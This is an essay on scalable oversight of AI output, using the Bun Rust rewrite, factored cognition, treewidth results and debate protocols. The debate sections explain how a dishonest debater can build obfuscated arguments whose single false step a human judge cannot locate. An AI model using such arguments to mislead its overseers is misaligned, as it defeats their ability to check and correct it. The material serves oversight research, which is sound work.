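# Which AI oversight judgments can be checked in parts, and which depend on the whole

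## What it means to check a judgment in parts

Overseeing an AI system means deciding whether to accept what it has produced, such as a piece of code, a proof, a summary, a plan, a forecast or advice on a moral trade-off. The overseer is the person or trusted system that decides. The overseer can check some of these products piece by piece. For others, an experienced judge seems to reach a verdict from the whole and to be unable to write out all the grounds for it. Telling the two kinds apart matters more now that AI systems produce far more than people can read.

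A large change to Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, illustrates the problem. Until 2026, Bun's developers wrote most of it in a language called Zig. In May 2026 its creator, Sumner, had copies of Anthropic's model Claude translate the Zig code, about half a million lines, into another language, Rust. According to his account, *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), up to 64 copies worked at once for eleven days, and the finished change added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner works at Anthropic, which had bought Bun the previous December, so he isn't a neutral source, though he is fairly candid about what went wrong. He had to approve the change before it could take effect, which raises the question of what he could base that approval on.

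### Three grounds for approval

An overseer can trust a learned evaluation, meaning a verdict that comes from trained intuition, human or machine, without written steps. Two other copies of Claude reviewed every piece of the Bun translation. They saw the new code without the writer's reasoning and were told to assume it was wrong. They caught real bugs, including code that compiled and looked plausible but freed a block of memory while an outside library was still using it. An objection like that comes with a reason that any competent programmer can follow. When the reviewer finds nothing, there is no such reason to follow, and the overseer has only the reviewer's track record to go on.

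An overseer can also check explicit reasons. Rust attracted Sumner partly because its compiler does this for memory. In Zig, somebody had to work out at each place in the code when a block of memory could safely be freed and which code should free it. The Rust compiler applies fixed rules to the same question and rejects code that breaks them, except in passages marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of the new code.

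The overseer can also wait for the outcome and test the judgment against it, ignoring the reasons behind the judgment. Bun's test suite was a similar check, run before the merge, with over a million assertions about what the program should do and none about why. The whole suite passed, but the translation still introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked and then stopped working), all since fixed. Learning about failures this way was acceptable for Bun because its team could repair the resulting crashes and misprinted text. An outcome check is much less suitable where the first failure is irreversible.

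### Which parts depend on which

A dependency graph shows what an explicit check of the Bun change would involve. It has a dot for every part of the change and a line between two dots wherever the verdict on one part depends on the other. A local check needs only a small, known portion of the material, such as one part and the few parts connected to it.

Two of the 19 regressions look different on such a drawing. In the first, the old Zig code made a function call inside an assertion, a line that stops the program if some condition fails. Zig runs that call in every build. Rust release builds omit the assertion that replaced it, along with the call, so a feature that refreshes a web page during development broke for some projects. A reviewer could have seen this from a few lines of code and one fact about each language.

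The second began when the translation set the size of a storage block to a placeholder value of 64, where the original had used a much larger number. This cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached. The smaller block size also made it possible for them to trigger an old off-by-one error carried over from the Zig code, and Bun crashed. Whether that error matters depends on the block size, so a reviewer who sees only the error or only the block size cannot tell whether there is a problem.

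Sumner traces most of the regressions to code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. These regressions are more like the assertion fault than the block size fault. The Bun record is therefore poor evidence that code review depends on the whole. It mostly shows that learned evaluation missed faults that a local check, with the right question, would have found. However, the record covers only known regressions, and faults that depend on several parts at once probably take the longest to discover.

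### Factored cognition

Factored cognition is the best-known proposal for replacing intuition with explicit steps. *Factored Cognition*, from the research non-profit Ought, defines it as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought set out the scheme and its strict rules in a 2018 talk.

A person receives a question in a workspace. She can answer it, make notes or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to a different person in a fresh workspace, who has the same options and perhaps fifteen minutes. Each person sees only their own question and the answers to their own sub-questions. Answers go back to whoever asked, so the questions form a tree with the original at its root. The workers are isolated so that none of them can build up a private understanding over days, so anything they pass to each other has to be in writing.

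A million lines of code is too long to include in a question, so messages may contain pointers, which are references to a large object that a worker can open piece by piece or pass along unopened. For example, "Does this file behave like that one?" stays short because it uses a pointer for each file.

For Bun, the root question would be whether the change is safe to merge, and the obvious first split is by file. There were 1,448 Zig files. At fifteen minutes each, checking them would take 362 hours, which is nine weeks for one person or an afternoon for a hundred. That is manageable, but it would miss any fault that appears only when two files are considered together. At the same rate, checking all 1,047,628 pairs of files would take about 131 working years, and checking every group of three would take some 63,000. If a fault could involve a group of any size, the number of groups to check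 would double with each file added.

The arithmetic is crude, but it gives a feel for reconstruction cost, the number of explicit steps needed to reach the verdict that a learned evaluation gives at once. Nobody would really check all pairs. If the dependencies are sparse, so that each part depends directly on only a few others, most pairs have no line between them and the overseer can skip them, provided that somebody knows where the lines are. (Sparseness alone does not guarantee a cheap check; the better measure is treewidth, roughly how many parts somebody must hold in mind together when working through the graph in the best order.)

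The 2018 talk had its own example of a judgment that takes a lot of work to rebuild from parts, namely whether two sentences contradict each other. A native speaker can tell immediately. A tree of workers who may not rely on their feel for the language would have to build up the meaning of each sentence from the meanings of all possible pairs of its sub-phrases, which was acknowledged in the talk to be computationally intractable.

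The talk named other hard cases too. One was a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has solved dozens of easier problems and built up concepts along the way, which a worker with fifteen minutes has not done. The talk offered only a tentative idea of what could replace that preparation. Another case was judging whether a politician's statement is true. People who do this seem to adjust an opaque inner model as evidence comes in, using rules of thumb that they find hard to put into words. Code review is somewhat similar. A programmer who has maintained Bun for years remembers relevant warnings, without being prompted, when she sees a certain pattern. If the review is split into isolated questions, the pattern may appear in one workspace while the person who would have recognised it is working in another.

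None of this shows that the tree cannot solve these problems, since the scheme can run any algorithm. If it fails on a problem, it fails because workers with little time each could not find the right breakdown. Ought proposed having the tree do that search too, with a first sub-question about which approach to take and a second about the result of taking it. That may work, but people often find a good way to divide a subject only after studying it for a long time, which the time limit rules out.

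### Why the tree could be exponential, and who pays

If every worker asks two sub-questions, the number of workers in the bottom row doubles with each new level and passes a million after twenty levels. This didn't worry the speaker, because nobody was ever going to run the full tree.

The plan was to grow the tree in rounds. In the first round, a person answers questions with the help of two assistants, which makes a tree of three workspaces. Developers then train a model to give the answers that this team gives. In the next round, copies of the model serve as the assistants, so three workspaces stand in for seven, and the developers train a new model on that team's answers. Adding helpers is called amplification, and training the model is called distillation. After *n* rounds, a fast model approximates a tree whose size is on the order of 2ⁿ. The model has to replace whole branches because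 automating 90% of individual workers in a doubling tree would let the same number of people support little more than three extra levels.

An overseer who has to decide on a code change by Friday is in a different position from someone designing a training scheme. She can run the tree, which takes more computation, or use the distilled model, which copies the tree's answers but not its steps. The distilled model gives her a verdict without written reasons, so she is back to relying on a learned evaluation, which the explicit check was supposed to replace.

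The distilled model has an advantage over an ordinary trained intuition if errors stay small from one round of training to the next, because its developers trained it in each round to imitate teams small enough to follow. But Ought warned in its own presentation that an imitator that is confidently wrong even fairly rarely could set off a cascade of bad steps. Somebody would also still need to verify that the model was a faithful copy, possibly by inspecting the inside of the network. Ought expected that distillation would not work at all in some domains.

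An overseer can do less work by letting two AI systems argue and following only the branch they disagree about, but this runs into the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a long argument is wrong somewhere and nobody can find the error. Otherwise, an overseer who wants reasons at the time of approval must do all the work of reconstructing them, and whether she can do so depends on the judgment.

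### What overseers do in 2026

Laboratories mostly rely on learned evaluation and outcomes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols (methods for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors) in production. Laboratories do not publish everything, so undocumented use is possible. The same paper argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers well before its difficulty does. It proposes a kind of oral examination, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to auditors without AI help. No single person has to understand all of the research, as long as, for each important aspect, someone in the room does.

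Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reported that code per engineer at the company had grown 200% in a year. It called review a bottleneck and said customers reported that many of their changes were skimmed rather than read closely. In October, the company described how the team behind Claude Code, its programming agent, now reviews changes. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of that post, Anthropic's main code repository went from about 2,500 changes a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. For Claude Code, several agents look for bugs in parallel and others vote on each finding. A classifier then sorts changes into three risk tiers. The lowest needs no human approval, the middle needs one and the highest needs two. Before each merge, the system repeats the automated checks against the latest version of the code, because two changes that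 pass separately can break it together.

This looks a little like factored cognition, with the work divided among agents. But Anthropic defends it by citing outcomes. Between June and September, merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to reverse fell by over 40%. Those are the company's own figures, and a reversal rate counts only the faults somebody noticed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights another claim from Anthropic's post, that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

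Other evidence shows a similar but less extreme pattern. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code those same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, which is a reason to treat the numbers with caution.

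In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) estimate from Anthropic's disclosures that staff there read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 agent transcripts that automated monitors flag each week. People still make consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, but the researchers expect companies to start delegating these too. Such decisions can have severe effects that are hard to reverse, so the usual practice of merging a change, watching for problems and rolling it back does not work for them.

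### Six judgments

We have to work out separately for each judgment how far explicit checking could replace that habit. Six judgments cover most of what overseers approve, and the answer is not obvious for any of them.

- Code changes: most lines make sense on their own, but a number in one place can wake a dormant fault in another, as it did in Bun.
- Summaries of long documents: a reader can hold each sentence against the passage it came from, but an omission or a slant belongs to no sentence in particular.
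- Proofs: a machine can check every step once somebody has written the proof in a formal language, which leaves open whether the formal statement is the theorem that people had in mind.
- Strategic plans: each step may be feasible while the steps together compete for the same money and time, and rivals respond to the plan as a whole.
- Value trade-offs: people often feel that every consideration bears on every other, yet a simple weighted sum might reproduce most of their verdicts.
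- Forecasts about chaotic systems: tiny errors grow until no chain of reasons can carry the conclusion, but where the outcome arrives within days, an overseer can score the forecaster without looking at any reasons at all.

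## Mathematical results on dependencies and the cost of checking

Suppose a program has 30 on/off settings that affect its memory use, and it crashes if the total goes over a limit. Before approving the program, the overseer wants to know whether any combination of settings can crash it. There are 2³⁰ combinations, just over a billion. Whether she can avoid checking them all depends on which settings interact. In the dependency graph, she joins two settings with a line if the memory one uses depends on whether the other is on.

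### Removing one part at a time

The easiest case is a chain, where setting 1 interacts only with setting 2, setting 2 also interacts with setting 3, and so on. Suppose settings 1 and 2 together use 5 MB if both are on, 2 MB if only setting 1 is on, 3 MB if only setting 2 is on, and nothing if both are off. The overseer is looking for the worst case. Together, the two settings use at most 5 MB if setting 2 is on and at most 2 MB if it is off. She writes down those two numbers and can then ignore setting 1.

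She then removes setting 2 in the same way. For each of the four combinations of settings 2 and 3, she adds the memory for that pair to the 5 or the 2 from the previous step, then keeps the larger total for each position of setting 3. One number remains at the end of the chain, the highest memory use any combination can reach. If it is below the limit, no combination crashes the program.

Computer scientists call this method variable elimination. Each step needs a table with one entry for every combination of values of the part she is removing and the remaining parts that interact with it. In a chain, each table covers two parts and has four entries, so 30 steps take about 120 entries.

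A part with several neighbours takes more work to remove. The number she writes down depends on all its neighbours at once, so she has to draw new lines joining them to each other. The width of the graph is the largest number of neighbours any part has when she removes it, using the order that makes this largest number as small as possible. For *n* yes-or-no parts and width *w*, she has to fill in about *n* × 2^(*w*+1) table entries.

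If the 30 settings form a grid of 5 rows and 6 columns, and each interacts with the settings directly above, below and beside it, the overseer can remove them column by column. Each setting has at most five neighbours when she removes it, so the width is 5. A table has up to 64 entries, and the whole job takes about 1,920 entries. If every setting interacts with every other, the width is 29 and the first table has 2³⁰ entries.

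A modern computer can easily handle a billion entries, but the number needed grows quickly as settings are added. With 60 settings, the chain needs 240 entries and a 5-by-12 grid needs 3,840, while full interaction needs more than a billion billion.

The order of removal matters too. If one setting interacts with the other 29 and those don't interact among themselves, removing the central setting first joins all the others together and produces a table of a billion entries. Removing the outer ones first never requires a table of more than four entries. *Bucket elimination* (Dechter, 2013), which presents many older algorithms as versions of this method, gives a less extreme example with six variables. No recorded table covers more than two variables in one order, but one covers three in the reverse order. Finding the best order is hard in general, although fast methods exist for graphs of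 small width.

A check can therefore take a lot of computation even when dependencies are sparse. A 38 by 38 grid has about as many parts as Bun had Zig files, and no part has more than four neighbours. But the grid's width is 38, so a single table can have 550 billion entries. A chain with the same number of parts would need fewer than 6,000 entries across all its tables.

### Checking an answer and ruling out the others

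Now suppose someone gives the overseer one combination of settings and claims it crashes the program. To check this, she looks up the memory use for each interacting pair and adds it up. That takes 29 lookups in the chain and 435 if every setting interacts with every other. The width doesn't matter here because she isn't searching for a combination.

The width matters when the claim is that *no* combination crashes the program, because that claim covers a billion cases. A reported crash can be checked by running the one combination that caused it.

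Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) uses the example of a safe to show how much checking parts separately can shorten a search. The safe has ten dials with a hundred positions each. A thief who tries combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct position, the thief can set them one at a time and needs about 500. Someone who already has the combination can test it in a single try, with or without the clicks. If the dials are silent, showing that no other combination opens the safe would require trying all the others.

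Engineers already treat some approvals as searches of this kind. *Substructure in SAT* (Williams, 2013) describes how they turn a program or circuit into a huge logical formula and check whether any input produces some undesired behaviour. A formula might have a million variables and five million clauses (the conditions that a solution must meet). If the solver proves that no solution exists, no input can produce that behaviour. The same tools find security exploits, which is easier because one working input is enough.

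Much of what an overseer approves involves both kinds of claim. For instance, running a written plan through a simulator may take little computation, but showing that no better plan exists may take a lot.

Low width doesn't always make it tractable to find the best answer either. For example, a doctor might want the most probable combination of diseases, averaged over everything she hasn't measured. According to Kwisthout (2015), low width is not enough for problems of this type. It helps if, in addition to low width, each variable has few possible values and the best answer is much more probable than its rivals. Approximating the best answer is also intractable in general.

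### Depending on everything can still be cheap

Knowing that a judgment depends on the whole does not settle how hard it is to check. Parity is the standard example. The parity of 30 bits is whether the number of ones is odd or even. Changing any single bit changes the answer, whatever the others are, so the answer depends on the whole as completely as an answer can.

Parity also has the highest possible interaction order. The interaction order is the largest number of parts whose joint effect cannot be written as a sum of effects of smaller groups. A weighted sum of considerations has interaction order 1, however many considerations it includes. The memory problem above has interaction order 2, because the total is a sum over pairs. The parity of 30 bits has interaction order 30. If even is scored as +1 and odd as −1, flipping any bit reverses the score. A function that ignores that bit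 stays the same, so it has zero correlation with the score across all possible inputs. A sum of functions that each ignore at least one bit therefore also has zero correlation with the score, so it can't equal parity.

Yet a child can work out the parity in 29 steps by going along the row and remembering only whether the total so far is odd or even. Each step needs only that running parity and one new bit.

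On a dependency graph of the 30 bits alone, every bit has a line to every other and the width is 29. If the running notes appear on the graph as parts of their own, each depends only on the previous note and one bit, and the width falls to 2. The question hasn't changed, but somebody has found useful intermediate results. (Lemmas do the same for proofs, which can become far longer without them.)

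A check that takes little work can still be sensitive to small mistakes. If the overseer skips one bit at random, her answer is no better than chance, so spot checks are useless. If she gets each of the 29 steps right 99% of the time, her final answer is right only about 78% of the time. A conclusion is stable if it holds despite small errors in its steps, and stability matters a great deal for long arguments.

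Checking every pair of parts also covers everything without taking exponential time. Doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. At one second per pair, a single computer would check all the pairs of Bun's 1,448 files in 12 days, and a thousand computers would take under 20 minutes. No realistic number of computers could check 2¹⁴⁴⁸ combinations.

It is useful to sort judgments into three classes by what an explicit check would cost.

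| Class | What the check involves | Example with 30 parts | The same with 60 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Each step needs a small, known portion, and few parts have to be in mind together | Worst case in a chain of settings: about 120 table entries | About 240 |
| Global but cheap | The verdict depends on everything, but a known procedure reaches it in a manageable number of steps | Parity: 29 steps. All pairs: 435 checks | 59 steps. 1,770 checks |
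| Global and exponential as far as known | No known procedure avoids exponential growth in general | Worst case when every setting interacts with every other: about a billion entries | Over a billion billion |

A judgment is in the exponential class only as far as known, and it can move out when someone finds a better procedure. Parity, for example, would look exponential to somebody who had never thought of keeping a running note. Mathematicians have not proved that no better procedure exists for the general problem. So when an expert can't say how she reached a verdict, that is weak evidence about its class, because there may be a short procedure that nobody has written down.

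### Whether high width makes checking expensive

*The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010) gives a reason to doubt that a cleverer method than variable elimination could ignore the width. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones directly influence which, for example from diseases to symptoms. Inference means calculating how probable one quantity is, given the observed values of others. Researchers already knew that inference is fast when the width is small. The paper showed that no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can handle unbounded width in polynomial time (within some fixed power of the network's size), unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. That unproven hypothesis concerns formulas whose clauses each have three variables. If it is true,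 deciding whether such a formula has a solution takes, in the worst case, time exponential in the number of variables.

The proof starts from constraint satisfaction problems, in which each variable must be given a value so that every listed pair of variables has an allowed combination. Marx showed in 2007 that, if the hypothesis holds, the time needed to solve these problems grows steeply with width. Kwisthout and colleagues turned each problem into a network with a final node whose probability is above zero exactly when a solution exists. A fast inference method would therefore solve the constraint problems quickly too, which contradicts Marx's result.

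Combining the constraints was difficult. The final node has to be true only if every constraint holds, and connecting all of them directly to it would greatly increase the width. Even a branching tree of "and" nodes could do so. Running the "and" nodes along the existing structure of the problem instead increases the width by at most three. This works like the running note in the parity example, and it shows that a verdict can depend on every constraint without adding much to the work of checking.

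The result doesn't mean that every wide network is hard. An algorithm might still exploit special features of a network, such as a particular arrangement of arrows, and the paper leaves open whether such features can be found. Some wide problems outside Bayesian networks are easy. A large set of parity conditions can have any width, but ordinary algebra takes only roughly *n*³ steps to solve the set or prove that it has no solution. High width therefore suggests that a problem may be hard, but the difficulty also depends on the content of the conditions, as well as the pattern of lines.

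Memory may also be a limit. Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout (2022) suggest in *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* that deterministic inference needs storage exponential in the width, though this relies on a further conjecture. If so, an overseer who wants written reasons might not have room for the intermediate results.

### Nearly decomposable systems

These results would matter less if the things overseers judge rarely had high width. Simon gave the classic argument that most complex systems are easier than they look. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours the temperature is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms. After several days it is nearly even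 throughout the building.

Simon called such a system nearly decomposable. Each room behaves almost independently of the others in the short run. In the long run, it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to track temperature across the whole building.

Simon admitted that very few of all imaginable systems have this property, but he thought it was common in nature and society. He called systems in which nearly everything is linked about equally strongly to everything else "far rarer and less typical". In an economy, for example, the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other commodities and some totals such as the average price level. He made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most of the economy.

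Adding one part that interacts with all the others increases the width by only one. A chain of 29 settings plus a central setting linked to all of them needs about 240 table entries, compared with 120 for a plain chain of 30. The number of entries is higher if the central part has many possible values, as a budget or a price level does, but it still doesn't grow exponentially with the number of parts.

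There are better reasons for caution. Simon himself raised the possibility that people notice mainly the systems they can take apart, because the others are too complicated to observe or understand. He left open how much of the apparent order in the world comes from this. Critics have also questioned how well Simon's account fits society. *Complex systems* (2011) points out that labour unions and lobby groups affect politics without being parts of the state, and one business lobby may influence both a government's policy and a healthcare system's strategy. *Simon on complexity* (2013) calls his view of social complexity "significantly incomplete" in light of later work.

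For an overseer, the main problem is probably that ignoring a weak link between parts may still produce a large error in the verdict. Ignoring a small flow of heat through a wall produces only a small error in a temperature, but a program either crashes or it doesn't. Bun's old off-by-one error had almost no effect on the rest of the program's behaviour until a storage block became smaller. Near decomposability is a good reason to expect local checks to predict roughly how a system behaves, but a much weaker reason to expect them to find the rare combination that breaks it.

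### Small sets of variables that make a problem easy

In the program where one central setting interacts with all the others, an overseer can also fix that setting. She assumes it is on and solves the simple chain that remains, then assumes it is off and solves the chain again. Dechter describes the same effect in the six-variable example, where observing the value of one well-placed variable allows the algorithm to proceed as if the graph were a tree.

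Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003), in *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity*, used a similar idea to explain why solvers could handle practical logical formulas with up to a million variables, even though deciding whether a formula has a solution is hard in the worst case. They argued that many of these formulas contain a small backdoor, in a sense unrelated to security: a set of variables for which some choice of values makes the rest of the problem simple enough for a fast routine inside the solver to finish.

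They tested this on five formulas from practical problems. A logistics planning problem had 6,783 variables and a backdoor of only 12. Twelve yes-or-no variables can be set in 4,096 ways, few enough for a computer to try them all easily. The backdoors in the other formulas had between 14 and 53 variables, out of totals between 1,235 and 8,704. But 53 variables can be set in about 9 quadrillion ways, so a solver that finishes quickly on that formula must be doing more than trying them all.

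In all five cases the task was to find a solution, but an overseer approving a design usually needs to know that no failure exists. This requires what Williams and colleagues call a strong backdoor, a set of variables for which *every* choice of values leaves a problem that the fast routine can decide. In 2003 they were still adapting their method to look for strong backdoors. Later experiments found small ones in some practical problems, including car configuration.

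The solver also has to find the right variables. There are more than 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783, so guessing blindly is impractical, and solvers use rules of thumb to decide which variable to try next. Restarting the solver repeatedly gives a solution in polynomial time if the rule has a constant chance of picking a backdoor variable each time and the backdoor's size grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of variables.

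This suggests that learned evaluation can help choose what to check. An experienced reviewer who can't justify a verdict may still be good at identifying the dozen parts that matter. The overseer can then use the fast routine to check every combination of those parts. If the routine rules out a failure each time, the proof is complete, whether or not the reviewer's intuition was trustworthy. If the routine gets stuck, the overseer has lost some time but hasn't approved anything by mistake.

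However, Williams notes that for two common types of fast routine, almost all sufficiently dense random formulas have no small backdoor. A formula can also be easy in practice without a small backdoor, for example if it has a huge number of large ones. Under an assumption from complexity theory, *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) shows that some formulas have backdoors that are easy to find but whose variables are hard to set correctly.

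Ten years after the original paper, Williams still considered it an open question why practical problems have small backdoors. One possibility he raised is that engineers produce these formulas by very regular methods from designs that are already very regular. If that is right, the backdoor sizes measured on human designs might not carry over to designs that AI systems produce by other methods.

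### What worst-case theorems leave open

A worst-case theorem describes the hardest problems an algorithm could be given, but an overseer usually has just one problem to check. If its width is low, and she can draw the dependency graph and find a good order of removal, the bound on the work holds for her problem. High width does not imply that her problem is hard, because it could be one of the many with a small backdoor, or have a running note that nobody has thought of yet.

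Average-case theorems would be closer to what she needs, but they require a precise description of which problems come up and how often. Williams and colleagues observe that defining this distribution for real problems is generally an open problem in itself. The distributions simple enough for theorems seem quite unlike those people meet in practice.

All these results also take the dependency graph as given. For 30 program settings, an engineer might extract it from the code. For a strategic plan or a moral trade-off, someone has to decide what the parts are and which of them interact, and the bound applies only to the graph that person draws. If the graph omits an important interaction, a check can take little work and cover the whole graph but still give the wrong answer.

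## Debate over long arguments: theorems and human trials

A person may be able to check any single step of a long argument but not have time to read all of it. Debate is a proposed way to judge such an argument from one small part. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two AI systems to argue against each other. One defends an answer, the other looks for flaws, and a human judge, the overseer here, decides which one won.

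### Following one branch

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a pull request, a proposed change to a program. One AI, the coder, has written the change, and another, the reviewer, checks it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The coder traces through the function and argues that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version, so the judge now only has to look up a version number.

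The whole argument for the change is a tree, like the trees of questions in factored cognition. If every claim rests on 12 sub-claims and the tree has three levels of sub-claims, there are 1,728 claims at the bottom. The debaters follow one path down the tree, so the judge sees only one of those bottom claims.

Checking a single path through an argument can settle the debate if the debater who disputes the claim chooses the path. Suppose Alice, one of the AI systems, states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and Bob, the other, says she is wrong. Alice must then state how many are in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob picks it. They repeat this with the half he picked, and after about 30 rounds only one number remains, which the judge tests to see whether it is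 prime. If Alice's original count was correct, Bob cannot win.

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with limited time could settle any problem that a computer can solve in a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer would take, provided the debaters are perfect and have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited power, and Bob has to know which half of the range Alice got wrong. For very large numbers, that may be as hard as counting the primes himself. Debate relies on lies being harder to tell than to refute, and Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could establish whether this holds in a given setting.

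### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on trials in which people played both the debaters and the judge. The questions were physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The researchers accepted judges who got all five questions right on a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong. These judges could follow an argument but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves.

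At first, dishonest debaters were evasive or ambiguous, so the researchers changed the rules to stop them. One new rule let a debater ask the opponent's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, what an earlier statement meant. One dishonest tactic still worked after all the changes.

A simple version uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it has smaller prime factors, but nobody knows what they are. The honest debater presents the test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But to keep identifying a false claim as the ranges narrow, she would have to factor the number, which is thought to be infeasible. Halving the range exposed Alice's lie about primes, but it doesn't expose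 this one, because the debater in Bob's role can't tell which half to pick.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint, saying that some step in the proof of the test must be wrong, though he can't say which. Every step of the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step of the dishonest one, so the judge can't tell them apart unless she checks a great many steps.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a debate judge, since the honest side could probably explain that factoring is much harder than proving the test works. The physics arguments were harder to see through. To construct one, a debater starts with the answer he has to defend and looks for a related sub-claim. The sub-claim should be likely to be true if his answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. It should also sound like something an honest debater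 would say, and be substantial enough to help him if the judge accepts it when it is false. He argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies his answer, then supports the sub-claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, he either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

An obfuscated argument differs from an ordinary lie because the debater making it doesn't need to know where the error is.

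To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A that he thinks is 50% likely to be true. He claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. He can split each claim again in a similar way, and exactly one of the resulting four will be false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false. A judge would have to check 512 of them to have an even chance of finding it.

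The honest debater's best reply is that each claim has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest critic says roughly the same about a long honest argument. Barnes and Christiano describe honest physics arguments that already had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded. The largest disagreement at the end of a branch was between about 100% and 96% confidence. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable to ask.

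As far as the researchers could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. This is good evidence that the tactic exists, but not good evidence of how often it would work. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, they said they had not done so systematically.

The same reader suggested holding a debate about whether an argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater might have no reasons to offer. Someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another won't, but can't prove it to a judge who lacks that experience. Another reader proposed that both sides write out their whole arguments in advance and quote from each other's. Barnes and Christiano replied that this works only if the arguments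 are short enough to write out.

The trials led them to think that experts are justified in being 90% confident of an answer much more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument that establishes it with that confidence and that a layperson can check at every step. The expert's reasoning is short because it uses sophisticated concepts, which she trusts partly from experience, and the layperson's version has to do without those concepts. This claim is an impression rather than a measurement, but it seems plausible. If it is right, a well-founded learned evaluation can take a great deal of work to reconstruct as an argument that a layperson can check.

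### Writing the whole argument out

A theorem supports the reader's suggestion of writing everything down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes a method in which Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest side needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however large *T* is.

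*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later explanation of the method, uses the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. For each study, Alice predicts whether a human expert would find clear flaws, and Bob objects to one prediction. A human then looks at only that study. Obfuscation doesn't help Alice, because each step is small enough for Bob to check, so he can go through them all and find the wrong one.

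The drawback is that the full argument can be very long. An AI may solve a problem quickly using shortcuts it learned from huge amounts of data, and people may not be able to judge those shortcuts directly. If its solution has 10,000 steps and each one takes another 10,000 to justify to a person, the full argument has 100 million steps. Alice could save most of that work by writing out her own 10,000 steps and expanding only the one Bob disputes, for a total of 20,000. But Bob may not know which of the first 10,000 is wrong, and then the obfuscated arguments problem returns. In the pull request example, avoiding that problem would require documenting how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

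### Putting probabilities on the sub-claims

In prover-estimator debate, the debaters still follow a short path, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability of each. Alice then picks the sub-claim where she thinks he is most wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a human can judge. Alice's reward increases with the size of Bob's error, but only if she got the direction right.

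Suppose Alice has obfuscated her argument so that one of its 12 sub-claims is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 1 in 12 chance of being false. Alice can't gain much from the false sub-claim, because she will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only 1/12. If she obfuscates again at the next level, his estimate is off by at most 1/144.

If an honest Alice's conclusion needs all 12 sub-claims to be true, a dishonest Bob can set the probability of each slightly too low and reject the conclusion, even though he is nearly right about every sub-claim. Alice can only be sure of winning if her argument is stable, meaning that such small changes in probability would not overturn its conclusion.

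The July 2026 version of the paper defines stability differently from an earlier preprint, whose main theorem had an error. The old definition used the chance that a sub-claim is true given the answers to others (a conditional probability), while the corrected one uses the chance that each answer is wrong, taken by itself. Random errors are introduced into the correct answers to the sub-claims, in any pattern that leaves each answer wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable at that step if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, for every ε and every such pattern, including patterns in which the errors tend to occur together.

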